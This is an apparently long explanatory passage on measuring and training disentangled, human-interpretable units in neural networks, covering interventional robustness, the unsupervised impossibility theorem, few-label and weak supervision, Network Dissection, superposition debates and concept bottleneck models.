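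They then trained 36 networks on each of three sets of artificial images and introduced correlations between factors when testing them. In one comparison, a classifier trained on 1,000 examples predicted a factor from a single unit. Sufficiency predicted the classifier's accuracy best, and still predicted it well as dependence increased, while the other measures got much worse. This is partly because sufficiency is defined as how much a single unit reveals about a factor. A better test compared the measures with a score for how well units withstand forced changes to other factors. Minimality had a consistently strong positive correlation with that score, while most of the other measures had weak or negative correlations.

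Both scores, like other estimates of mutual information, depend on bin width, which can matter a lot for minimality. Ten equal bins between 0 and 1 would put the two values of Rudin and colleagues' bed unit, 0.90 and 0.95, in the same bin and hide the lamp information, but twenty bins would separate them. More bins also made minimality more sensitive in the nuisance test. Binning becomes impractical if a unit is a group of many neurons, because the number of bins grows exponentially with the size of the group.

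### Forcing the other factors to change

Minimality and sufficiency describe a unit's behaviour on a particular set of data. If every banana in the data were yellow and every strawberry red, a unit that responded only to colour would be perfectly minimal and sufficient *for shape*. If shape and colour matched only 99% of the time, the unit would still score 0.92 on both, but it would mistake a strawberry painted yellow for a banana.

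In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) define disentangling by what happens when somebody changes the factors. They imagine a robot that learns about objects from a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in certain colours, so shape and colour are correlated in the robot's data. But repainting an object doesn't change its shape. The correlation comes from the printer, which is a confounder, or common cause of both factors, as species is for fruit. Suter and colleagues call factors disentangled if none of them affects another, however strongly a confounder correlates them.

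Changing a factor from outside is an intervention on a cause, and it differs from selecting examples in which the factor already has the desired value. If you pick out the red fruit, one in ten is a banana. If you paint all the fruit red, half of them are still bananas:

P(banana | red) = 0.1

P(banana | do(red)) = 0.5

The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody sets the value by hand and so overrides whatever normally determines it.

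To test a shape unit, you hold the shape fixed, force the other factors to change, and see whether the unit moves. Suter and colleagues call the amount by which it moves the post-interventional disagreement (PIDA):

PIDA = d( E[Z | do(shape)], E[Z | do(shape, colour)] )

Here E is the unit's average value and d is a distance, such as the difference between the two averages. For each shape, they find the colour that moves the unit most, then average these largest shifts over the shapes. They divide this average by the same quantity computed with every factor free to change, and subtract the result from 1. The interventional robustness score is 1 if changing the colour never moves the unit, and 0 if fixing the shape does not reduce how far the unit moves.

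Suppose a unit outputs 1 for a banana and 0 for a strawberry, plus 0.1 if the fruit is yellow. If you fix the shape as banana and let colour vary as it does across all the fruit, half of which is yellow, the unit averages 1.05. Forcing the colour to yellow raises the average to 1.10 and forcing it to red lowers it to 1.00, a shift of 0.05 either way. The shift is the same for strawberries. Over all the photographs the unit averages 0.55, and it can be at most 0.55 away from that, so its robustness is 1 − 0.05/0.55 = 0.91.

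We can calculate this from the photographs alone, without painting any fruit. A hundred photographs include about 45 yellow bananas and five red ones, so a plain average over bananas is 1.09, which reflects the correlation. If each red banana counts nine times as much as each yellow one, the average becomes 1.05, the value an intervention would give. Suter and colleagues prove that this reweighting is valid when the factors don't affect each other.

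However, reweighting can't replace combinations that never occur. If the printer can't make red cubes, the data contain no evidence of what the unit would do with one, and the procedure takes its worst case only from the combinations it has. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of factors, so some are likely to be rare or missing when there are many factors. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2023) proposes a training criterion that requires only that every combination of the units' values be possible, however rare, so the units needn't be independent. In some experiments, this gave a relative improvement of more than 60% over existing methods.

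Suter and colleagues compared five unsupervised methods on pictures of simple shapes, with ten units per model. One unit tracked an object's size closely. It ranked in the top 18% of units on DCI's modularity measure and the top 33% on Ridgeway and Mozer's, but in the bottom 4% for robustness. Moving or turning the object could change the unit's value considerably without any change in size. The older modularity measures did not detect this because each effect was noisy, and part of the problem appeared only when several factors changed together.

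A unit can have a high robustness score and still carry little information about its factor. With ten kinds of fruit, a shape unit that only distinguishes bananas from everything else would have perfect robustness, though it couldn't be used to tell an apple from a pear. Robustness is therefore closer to minimality than to sufficiency, which fits Almudévar and Ortega's finding that minimality tracked robustness. The robustness score also compares only averages, so it doesn't detect a change in colour that makes the unit's output more erratic without moving its average.

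### The name transfer game

A unit can pass all of these tests and still be hard for a person to interpret. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) ask whether people can apply their own names for things to the machine's units without changing what the names mean.

They present alignment as a game. You get a set of knobs, each controlling one property of the input, and a display of the machine's units. You turn the "size" knob and watch the display. If you can work out which unit goes with size and what its readings mean, you name that unit "size". The machine is aligned with your vocabulary if you can do this for every property you have a name for.

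Formally, let the M's be the units that a person is supposed to understand and the G's the factors. Alignment requires that each of those units can be written as

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here π(j) picks out the one factor assigned to unit j, μ_j is the function that turns the factor into the unit's value, and N_j is independent noise. Two conditions must hold:

- **D1:** Every factor the person understands has at least one unit. As long as a unit's factor stays fixed, the unit doesn't change, even if somebody forces all the other factors to change.
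- **D2:** As the factor increases, the unit's average value (over the noise) always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to the causal kind of disentangling, once PIDA is generalised to detect any change in a unit's distribution, not just in its average. D1 ensures that changing the size factor affects only the size units. It allows several units for one factor, since each can be traced back to that factor.

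Disentangling alone does not satisfy D2, the additional requirement. Suppose fruit come in five sizes, and a unit represents them, from smallest to largest, by the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The unit depends only on size and has a different value for each size, so it is minimal, sufficient and perfectly robust. But as size increases, the unit's value falls, rises, falls and rises again. A person could memorise five values, but not thousands scrambled in a similar way. Most networks could decode the unit easily, so the scrambling is a problem only for the person.

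D2 is sometimes too strict. A layer that stores an angle as its sine and cosine fails, because both rise and fall as the object turns. With more than two kinds of fruit, it also isn't clear what it means for shape to "increase". Marconato and colleagues therefore also define alignment for blocks, in which a group of units represents a group of factors. Units within a block can mix its factors, as long as the mapping is reversible and the person can anticipate how the units will change. This definition allows sine and cosine, or a separate unit for each kind of fruit. It also requires the factors in a block to belong together in people's minds, so a block can't mix the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky. What people can anticipate is a psychological question, which this theoretical paper leaves to user studies.

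### Whose concepts, and which way the knobs turn

The factors that generated an image may not be the concepts a person uses to describe it. The biological processes that ripen an apple affect how it looks, but most people know little about them and describe its redness instead. Concepts also vary between people. A colour-blind person can't distinguish some colours that others can, and "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor and meaningless to a patient. Marconato and colleagues therefore apply their conditions to a particular person's concepts, not only to the factors behind the data. Labels from a public dataset may use a familiar word in a sense this person doesn't share, so a network could learn the labels perfectly and still be misaligned with the person's concepts.

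Some concepts also affect each other, a case Suter and colleagues rule out. Heating a piece of metal, for example, changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues argue that a person expects this, and wouldn't accept a unit as "temperature" if heating the metal left the colour unit unchanged. Block alignment handles this case without extra conditions, because heating the metal changes its actual colour and the colour unit changes with it.

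However, the game only covers how the person's knobs affect the machine's units. Someone correcting a network instead changes a unit directly. If you raise the temperature unit by hand, the colour unit may not change, because nothing inside the network connects the two. Marconato and colleagues show that this can happen even when both units are aligned.

They also say that perfect alignment doesn't guarantee understanding, since people can be inattentive or have too much information. Perfect alignment isn't always necessary, either. People can communicate despite small differences in what they mean by words, and a model that explains whether an apple is ripe may need an aligned "red" but not an aligned "blue".

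To measure alignment, they suggest scoring D1 and D2 separately. The interventional robustness score can serve for D1. For D2, a rank correlation can show whether larger changes in a factor produce larger changes in the unit. DCI with a linear predictor tests both conditions at once, but it can give a low score to a unit that satisfies D2 if the unit rises along a curve rather than a straight line. None of these measures is suitable when the concepts affect each other.

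### The verdicts on one shape unit

The table applies the definitions to the perfect shape unit when shape and colour match 90% of the time. For comparison, it includes the unit whose value is slightly higher for yellow fruit and a unit named "shape" that responds only to colour. The information scores assume bins narrow enough to separate values 0.1 apart.

| Test | Perfect shape unit | Shape unit, slightly higher for yellow | Colour unit named "shape" |
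|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Minimality for shape | 1 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sufficiency for shape | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Robustness with shape fixed | 1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Alignment with "shape" | Yes | No, fails D1 | No, fails D1 |

Modularity is the only metric that penalises the perfect shape unit. It also gives the misnamed colour unit exactly the same score, because it is calculated from whichever factor fits a unit best, regardless of the unit's name.

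The definitions differ most in how they score the unit that is slightly higher for yellow fruit. Modularity is 0 because you can recover the colour from the unit as reliably as the shape. Minimality is higher because much of that colour information follows from the shape. Robustness is higher still because it measures how far the unit moves, and colour moves it only a little. Robustness is probably the better guide for someone reading the unit, since 1.1 and 1.0 both look like "banana". But a later layer can amplify the small difference and use the colour, so minimality is the better guide to what the network could do with the unit.

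When shape and colour match 99% of the time, the misnamed colour unit's minimality and sufficiency rise to 0.92, while its robustness stays at 0. Of these scores, only robustness still reveals that the name is wrong, but it is hard to estimate from such data because the result would depend heavily on about five red bananas and five yellow strawberries in a thousand photographs.

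## Are labels needed?

All the scores in the last two sections require someone who knows the true factors, at least when testing a layer. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no training method can, in general, recover these factors from unlabelled pictures alone, which many researchers had hoped to do. They then trained thousands of models to see how well existing methods work in practice.

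### Two sets of factors behind the same pictures

The simplest case has two factors. Imagine pictures of lamps that differ only in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose they are independent and follow the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The probability density of a lamp is then

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the average lamp, so a plot of many lamps is a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

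u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The probability density of z depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u₁² + u₂², so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and Gaussian, with the same spread as z₁ and z₂. But each of them mixes size with brightness. For a lamp of average brightness that is one standard deviation larger than average, z = (1, 0) and u = (0.71, −0.71), so changing only the size changes both u₁ and u₂.

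Suppose a graphics program draws each lamp from its size and brightness. A second program could take u₁, roughly "large and bright", and u₂, roughly "bright for its size", convert them back to size and brightness, and draw the same lamp. These new factors are also reasonable ways to describe a lamp. The two programs produce exactly the same pictures, equally often, so a method trained only on the pictures must return the same representation for both. Its units therefore mix the factors of at least one program.

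The theorem covers any number of independent factors from two upwards, and any distribution with a density. There are always infinitely many functions f that turn the factors into new ones with exactly the same distribution, while every new factor depends on every old one:

∂f_i / ∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j (almost everywhere)

For most distributions, rotation alone isn't enough. If size and brightness are each spread evenly between two limits, the lamps fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. But you can stretch each factor separately until it follows the bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The new factors fill the original square evenly, but each one still mixes size and brightness.

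More pictures don't help, because the two programs agree on all of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even copying the labels of the most similar known examples becomes reliable with enough data.

An inductive bias, a built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, can help. For example, assuming that the observations are weighted sums of the factors rules out the stretching, and you can work out the rotation from the diamond. A classical result from 1994 shows that you can then recover independent factors, provided they aren't Gaussian. Real pictures may also have structure that a suitable bias could exploit, so Locatello and colleagues don't consider unlabelled disentangling hopeless in practice. But it works only if the bias matches the data, and you can't confirm that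 from the pictures alone.

### Twelve thousand models without labels

The six methods in their experiment were all variational autoencoders with added pressure towards separate units, in most cases a penalty on dependence between them. They trained each method on seven datasets, at six strengths of this pressure and from 50 random seeds, which fix arbitrary choices such as the network's starting weights. This produced more than 12,000 models. Four of the datasets showed cars, toys, coloured scenes and simple shapes, and the other three added random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* to the simple shapes.

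On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. With a lucky seed, a model trained at a bad setting often outscored an unlucky one trained at a good setting.

Good training runs are hard to recognise without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilds its pictures, had no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. Copying settings from another dataset did little better. Locatello and colleagues compared the best-scoring setting with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed but the same dataset and measure, the best-scoring setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the measure also changed.

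The experiments used six strengths fixed in advance, so some methods might have done better with others, and the pictures were all simple. Within those limits, the practical problem is narrower than the theorem might suggest. The methods do produce some well-separated models, but nobody can identify them without labels.

### A hundred labels

Very few labels are enough to tell which models have disentangled the factors. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) assumed that they had factor labels for 100 or 1,000 pictures from each of four datasets. A hundred pictures were 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset. They trained more than 52,000 models to compare two ways of using the labels.

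Models can be trained without labels, with the labelled pictures used only to choose the best run. With 100 labelled pictures, both the mutual information gap and DCI's modularity score ranked the models in much the same order as larger tests did. The SAP score was less reliable because computing it requires training classifiers, and 100 pictures can't include an example of each of the 183 types of car in the car dataset.

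The other way is to use most of the labels in training. Each factor gets its own unit, and the model is penalized when the unit's value disagrees with the label, while it still learns from the unlabelled pictures. With 100 labelled pictures, this beat choosing among runs trained without labels in 70.5% of trials. The unlabelled pictures were still important, since networks trained on the labelled pictures alone did worse than either approach on the toy dataset.

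Errors in the labels did little harm. When each label had a 10% chance of being random, training with labels still won 67.5% of the time. With coarse labels, which had at most five values per factor, it won 64.8% of the time. Leaving factors out did more harm. With labels for only two factors, the approaches tied at 100 pictures, and training with labels won 62.6% of the time at 1,000. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer exactly.

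Random label errors probably do less harm than the errors human annotators make, which can be systematic. If an annotator calls every dim lamp small, for example, a model could learn that mistake.

### Pairs and comparisons instead of labels

Some factors are easier to compare than to label. For example, listing styles of glasses is hard, but collecting photographs of different people wearing the same pair is easy. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what this weaker supervision can guarantee regardless of the model's inductive bias.

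They consider a model g that draws a picture from its units, and split disentangling into two properties. Suppose the objects vary in size, shape and colour, and z₁ is meant to be the size unit. The unit is *consistent* if the size never changes while z₁ stays fixed, whatever the other units do. It is *restricted* if changing z₁ alone changes nothing except the size. If "size" and "rest" stand for the true properties of the object in the picture, z′ for a freshly drawn value and E for an average, the conditions are:

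Consistency: E ‖size(g(z₁, z_rest)) − size(g(z₁, z′_rest))‖² = 0

Restrictiveness: E ‖rest(g(z₁, z_rest)) − rest(g(z′₁, z_rest))‖² = 0

A unit can be restricted without being consistent, or consistent without being restricted. If two units both affect size and nothing else, each is restricted but neither is consistent. A unit that alone determines size but also shifts the colour is consistent but not restricted. A unit disentangles size only if it has both properties.

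| What people supply | What it guarantees for size |
|---|---|
| Labels for size | Consistency |
| Pairs of pictures with the same size | Consistency |
| Judgements of which object is larger | Consistency |
| Pairs that differ only in size | Restrictiveness |
| Labels for size and for all the other factors | Both |

The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because it means that labelling size doesn't guarantee a disentangled size unit. Suppose there are six equally common colours on a wheel, and the sizes are 0, 1 and 2. A model could store size in one unit and *colour minus size* in another, much like the mixed factors that Higgins and colleagues' definition allowed. Fixing the size unit fixes the size, but raising it by one step while the other unit stays the same also moves the colour one step around the wheel. Colour minus size is spread as evenly as colour itself. This model therefore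 produces the same pictures with the same size labels, equally often, as one that stores size and colour separately, so no number of size labels can rule it out.

Adding a second kind of supervision can rule out the colour-minus-size unit. In two pictures that differ only in size, for example, that unit has different values, so the model can't draw the pair by changing the size unit alone. Training can also combine pairs in which size and shape change together with pairs in which size and colour do. This guarantees restrictiveness for size, the only factor that changes in both kinds of pairs.

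These guarantees assume that every factor can be recovered from the image and that the model reproduces the data distribution exactly, which trained models don't quite do. The predictions still held up well when Shu and colleagues trained 864 image generators on coloured scenes, supervising particular factors in each generator. The supervised factors generally scored highest on the property that the theory predicted.

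Consistency and restrictiveness were also strongly correlated, even though each model's training targeted only one of them. The supervision didn't guarantee this correlation, so it must have come from the models' inductive bias. Shu and colleagues suspect that the correlation led many researchers to believe that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it.

### Correlated factors favour the wrong answer

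The few-label results come from pictures whose factors were independent. Correlated factors make unsupervised disentangling harder. With independent factors, disentangled and mixed representations fit the data equally well, but Träuble and colleagues proved that with correlated factors, a model that assumes independent units can fit the data perfectly only if its units mix the factors.

Their example is foot length and body height. A model with an independent unit for each would generate every combination, including many very tall people with tiny feet. It would fit the data less well because it would assign too much probability to people who hardly occur there. A model can avoid this by using one unit for overall size and another for how much the feet differ from what that size would suggest.

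Their trained models did much the same. In one dataset of coloured scenes, an object's size and the viewing angle rose together. One unit typically followed this shared change, and another followed the small departures from it, much like u₁ and u₂ for the lamps. With the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38 on a measure of how entangled two factors are, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. When size and angle were independent, they scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller in the two other datasets tested at every strength of correlation, with scores of 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

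Labels undid much of the mixing even after training. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled pictures to fit a linear formula that recovered size and angle from the two mixed units. This cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17, but 10,000 labels cut it only to 0.15, still about twice the level of the other pairs. A linear formula can also fail when the factor has no natural order, such as an object's colour, or when the correlated factors are spread over more than two units. A nonlinear formula can do better in these cases.

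Training on pairs of pictures worked better than correcting the model afterward. The pictures in each pair differed in exactly one factor, and the method wasn't told which. Even when factors were strongly correlated, these models often got a perfect DCI modularity score. Such pairs are easy to produce with a graphics program, and successive frames of a video may come close, but it is hard to find two photographs of people that differ only in foot length.

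### Single units that match concepts unasked

The impossibility theorem leaves open whether the inductive biases of ordinary networks favour concepts that people recognise. The lamp units in Zhou and colleagues' scene network suggest that they do, to some extent. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the human judges in such studies with an automatic test.

They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared these with the places where annotators had marked each concept. The score is the intersection over union:

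IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels pass if they share eight pixels. It can't be much higher because a unit active at 0.5% of positions can cover at most a tenth of a concept that fills 5% of the pixels. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks compared.

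Researchers had reported that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as single units. If so, the lamp unit would be just one of countless interpretable directions. Bau and colleagues tested this on an AlexNet trained on scenes. They randomly rotated the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, as in the lamp example but in 256 dimensions. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused a smaller drop.

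The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can undo it and classify every scene exactly as before. Accuracy therefore can't explain why the original units lined up with concepts. Something about how the network is built or trained must favour that alignment. One likely reason is that the network sets each unit's negative values to zero separately, which treats individual units differently from arbitrary mixtures of them.

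The network's training labels covered only scenes, so this result supports the idea that some separation arises without concept labels. It doesn't show that the separation is complete, because the test matches each unit only to its best-fitting concept and doesn't measure what else the unit responds to.

### Superposition

By 2022, many researchers thought that single neurons respond to several unrelated things because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in small artificial networks.

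Two neurons can represent three features. Their activations define a point on a plane, and each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. A feature's reading is how far the point lies in that feature's direction. If only feature A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative readings to zero recovers A exactly. If A and B are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so this arrangement works well only for features that rarely occur together. If A's direction lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so it depends on all three features even if they are unrelated.

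On this view, looking for a concept in a single neuron is often a mistake. You first have to separate the layer's activations into features, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and a colleague found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought this was a way of storing the car compactly, but Cammarata now says no later part of the network recovers the car from that combination. In smaller versions of the same model, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of packing unrelated ones together. Cammarata thinks most remaining mixtures come from concepts that grow step by step. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy",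 then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

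*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, reports firmer measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some had several unrelated roles. Short written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, compared with random text.

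*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, there may be far too many for a person to read.

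At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons by switching them off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and the many neurons involved in a fact generally stood for concepts related to it. This is evidence against the idea that concepts are packed into neurons arbitrarily. They also found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, but that finding is about output, and a person reading activations also needs to know what caused them. You can't tell from the activation of their "John" neuron whether the text is about the password-cracking tool or the Gospel writer.

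### Choosing and naming the concepts

If Cammarata is right, networks already do much of the separation that researchers hoped to train into them. But a network's training affects which concepts it learns, and its size affects how finely it divides them. A small model may have one neuron for cars where a larger one has many, and a doctor who needs a unit for bone spurs may find none, or several. Labels let the doctor choose the concept in advance. In the lamp example, they also determine whether the units should represent size and brightness or the equally valid mixtures of the two.

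Someone also has to supply the concept names. Network Dissection needs no concept labels during training, but it needs them afterwards, and it can't correctly name a unit whose concept is missing from its list. Even with a long list, its name for a unit can differ from the one people choose. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, describes a unit that people called a window detector but the automatic method matched to a chequered texture. Names are also needed after training on pairs of pictures that differ in one unspecified factor, because such pairs can separate size from colour without showing which unit represents which.

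Labels can also make a detector more accurate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out existing neurons to detect harmful text. These did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Labelling one concept still does not restrict where else the network may store it. For example, if only size is labelled, a second unit can hold colour minus size, so a person who corrects the size unit by hand would change the colour as well.

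## How is a layer trained so that chosen units carry chosen concepts?

A network with a labelled unit for size may still compute its answer from size information stored elsewhere. A concept bottleneck model prevents this by computing the answer only from the labelled units. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but networks trained straight from pixels to answers soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple way to convert an ordinary network. You resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and penalise each unit when its value differs from its concept's label.

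Each training example is a triple (x, c, y): an input, a list of labels for k concepts, and the right answer. The concept encoder g turns the input into k concept scores, and the task predictor f turns the scores into an answer:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Training uses two losses, which measure how wrong the model is. The concept loss compares the scores with the concept labels, and the task loss compares the model's answer with the correct one. The trained model predicts the concepts itself, so new inputs need no labels.

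### One bird through the model

The standard dataset for these models is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowd workers labelled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes. Because the labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", all of them get that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species have, which left 112 concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that wing colour is split into several concepts, such as "red wings" and "brown wings". The 112 concepts form 28 such groups.

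Suppose the encoder receives a photograph of a crow. The table shows invented values for four of the encoder's 112 scores. Each score is the model's probability that the concept is present, and the loss is −ln of the probability the model gives to the correct label.

| Concept | Label | Score | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Black beak | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Medium size | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
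| Large size | 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

For birds, the task predictor is a single linear layer with a weight for every pair of species and concept. Each species' total is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Suppose the weights for these four concepts are 2, 2, 3 and 0 for the crow, and 2, 2, 0 and 3 for the raven. The crow's total is then 4.90 and the raven's is 5.35. If these were the only two candidates, the model would give the raven a probability of 61% and get the answer wrong.

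The mistake is easy to trace because the two species differ only in their size weights, and the model scored this bird as more likely to be large than medium. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses the same pair of birds to show that changing one concept by hand can change the model's answer.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two halves. In independent training, the task predictor learns from the true concept labels. It learns that 1, 1, 1, 0 means "crow", and receives scores like 0.40 only when the model is in use. Since all CUB birds of a species have the same labels, the predictor is trained on at most 200 different lists of concept labels, however many photographs there are.

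Sequential training trains the encoder first, then trains the task predictor on the encoder's predictions. For the crow, the task predictor receives the scores the encoder produced, paired with the answer "crow". If the encoder often confuses medium and large birds, the task predictor can learn to give size less weight.

Joint training adjusts both halves together to minimise a single sum:

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

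Here L_Y is the task loss, L_C is the loss for one concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept losses. Errors in the answer now also change the encoder. For the crow, both losses push the "medium size" score up. For other birds they can conflict, because a score that describes the wings slightly inaccurately may help identify the species. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, the method approaches sequential training.

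Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for birds. The formula adds up 112 concept losses, so together they weigh about as much as a single loss with a weight of 1.1. For knee X-rays, their other task, they used λ = 1 with ten concepts. When they tried 0.01 there, the scores matched the concepts less well.

None of these methods penalises a unit for holding information beyond its concept. As Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the concept loss makes a unit sufficient but does not make it minimal, as those terms were defined earlier.

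### Accuracy in 2020

The X-ray dataset has 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients. The model predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and its concepts are graded features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The knee errors below are root-mean-square errors, roughly the typical distance between the predicted grade and the right one.

| Training | Task predictor learns from | Encoder learns from | Birds misidentified | Knee error |
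|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | Concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts | Concept labels | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Predicted concepts | Concept labels and answers | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | Answers | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and sequential and joint training did slightly better than the ordinary network. On the birds, every bottleneck model did worse, though joint training made up most of the difference. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict concepts and species side by side, without requiring it to use the concepts to predict the species. It misidentified 16.2% of the birds, the lowest error of all the models. Training on the concept labels therefore helped, and the loss of accuracy came from requiring the network to predict species from the concepts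 alone.

The joint bird model had another advantage because its task predictor used the raw scores before the network converted them into probabilities. A version that used the probabilities had an error rate of 22.4%.

The models predicted the bird concepts with an error of 3.1–3.4%. Most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model that always predicted "absent" would also be right most of the time. F1 is a more informative measure because it combines precision (the share of predicted concepts that are really present) with recall (the share of present concepts that the model finds). The bottleneck models had an F1 of 0.92 out of 1. Koh and colleagues also tried to predict the concepts from a weighted sum of an ordinary network's units. This reached an F1 of only 0.77, which suggests that training for concepts helps when you know in advance which ones you need.

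Concept labels can also reduce the number of examples a model needs. On the X-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. The birds showed no comparable saving. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the concepts are a weighted sum of d input numbers plus noise, and the answer is a weighted sum of k concepts plus noise. With many examples, the error from imperfect training in an independent bottleneck model, divided by the same error in an ordinary model, is at most

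(kσ_Y²/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 1,000 input numbers, ten concepts and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the ratio is at most (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, the limit rises to about 0.5. A bottleneck therefore saves the most data when a few reliably labelled concepts determine the answer.

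### When the concepts leave something out

That calculation assumes that the input says nothing about the answer beyond what the concepts say. A concept set with this property is complete. In the notation used for minimal and sufficient units,

I(Y; X | C) = 0

where Y is the answer, X the input and C the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. CUB's 112 concepts are complete by construction, because each species has its own list of labels.

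Completeness is easy to lose. If you remove the size concepts from the example, the crow and the raven have identical labels. A task predictor that uses only the true labels must give both birds the same answer and get at least one wrong. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of CUB's 112 concepts, an independently trained model identified only 47.6% of the birds. Joint models lose less accuracy, partly because a score between 0 and 1 can carry information beyond its concept, as when the bed unit's exact value also revealed the lamp.

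People seldom know every concept they will need, and labelling each one costs money. Researchers have mainly responded by giving each concept more units or by adding unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared both approaches with a strict bottleneck that passes on one probability per concept. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary network | Strict bottleneck | Added unlabelled units | Vector per concept |
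|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two concepts | 99.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Birds, all 112 concepts | 73.4 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| Faces, 6 of 8 attributes | 26.8 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

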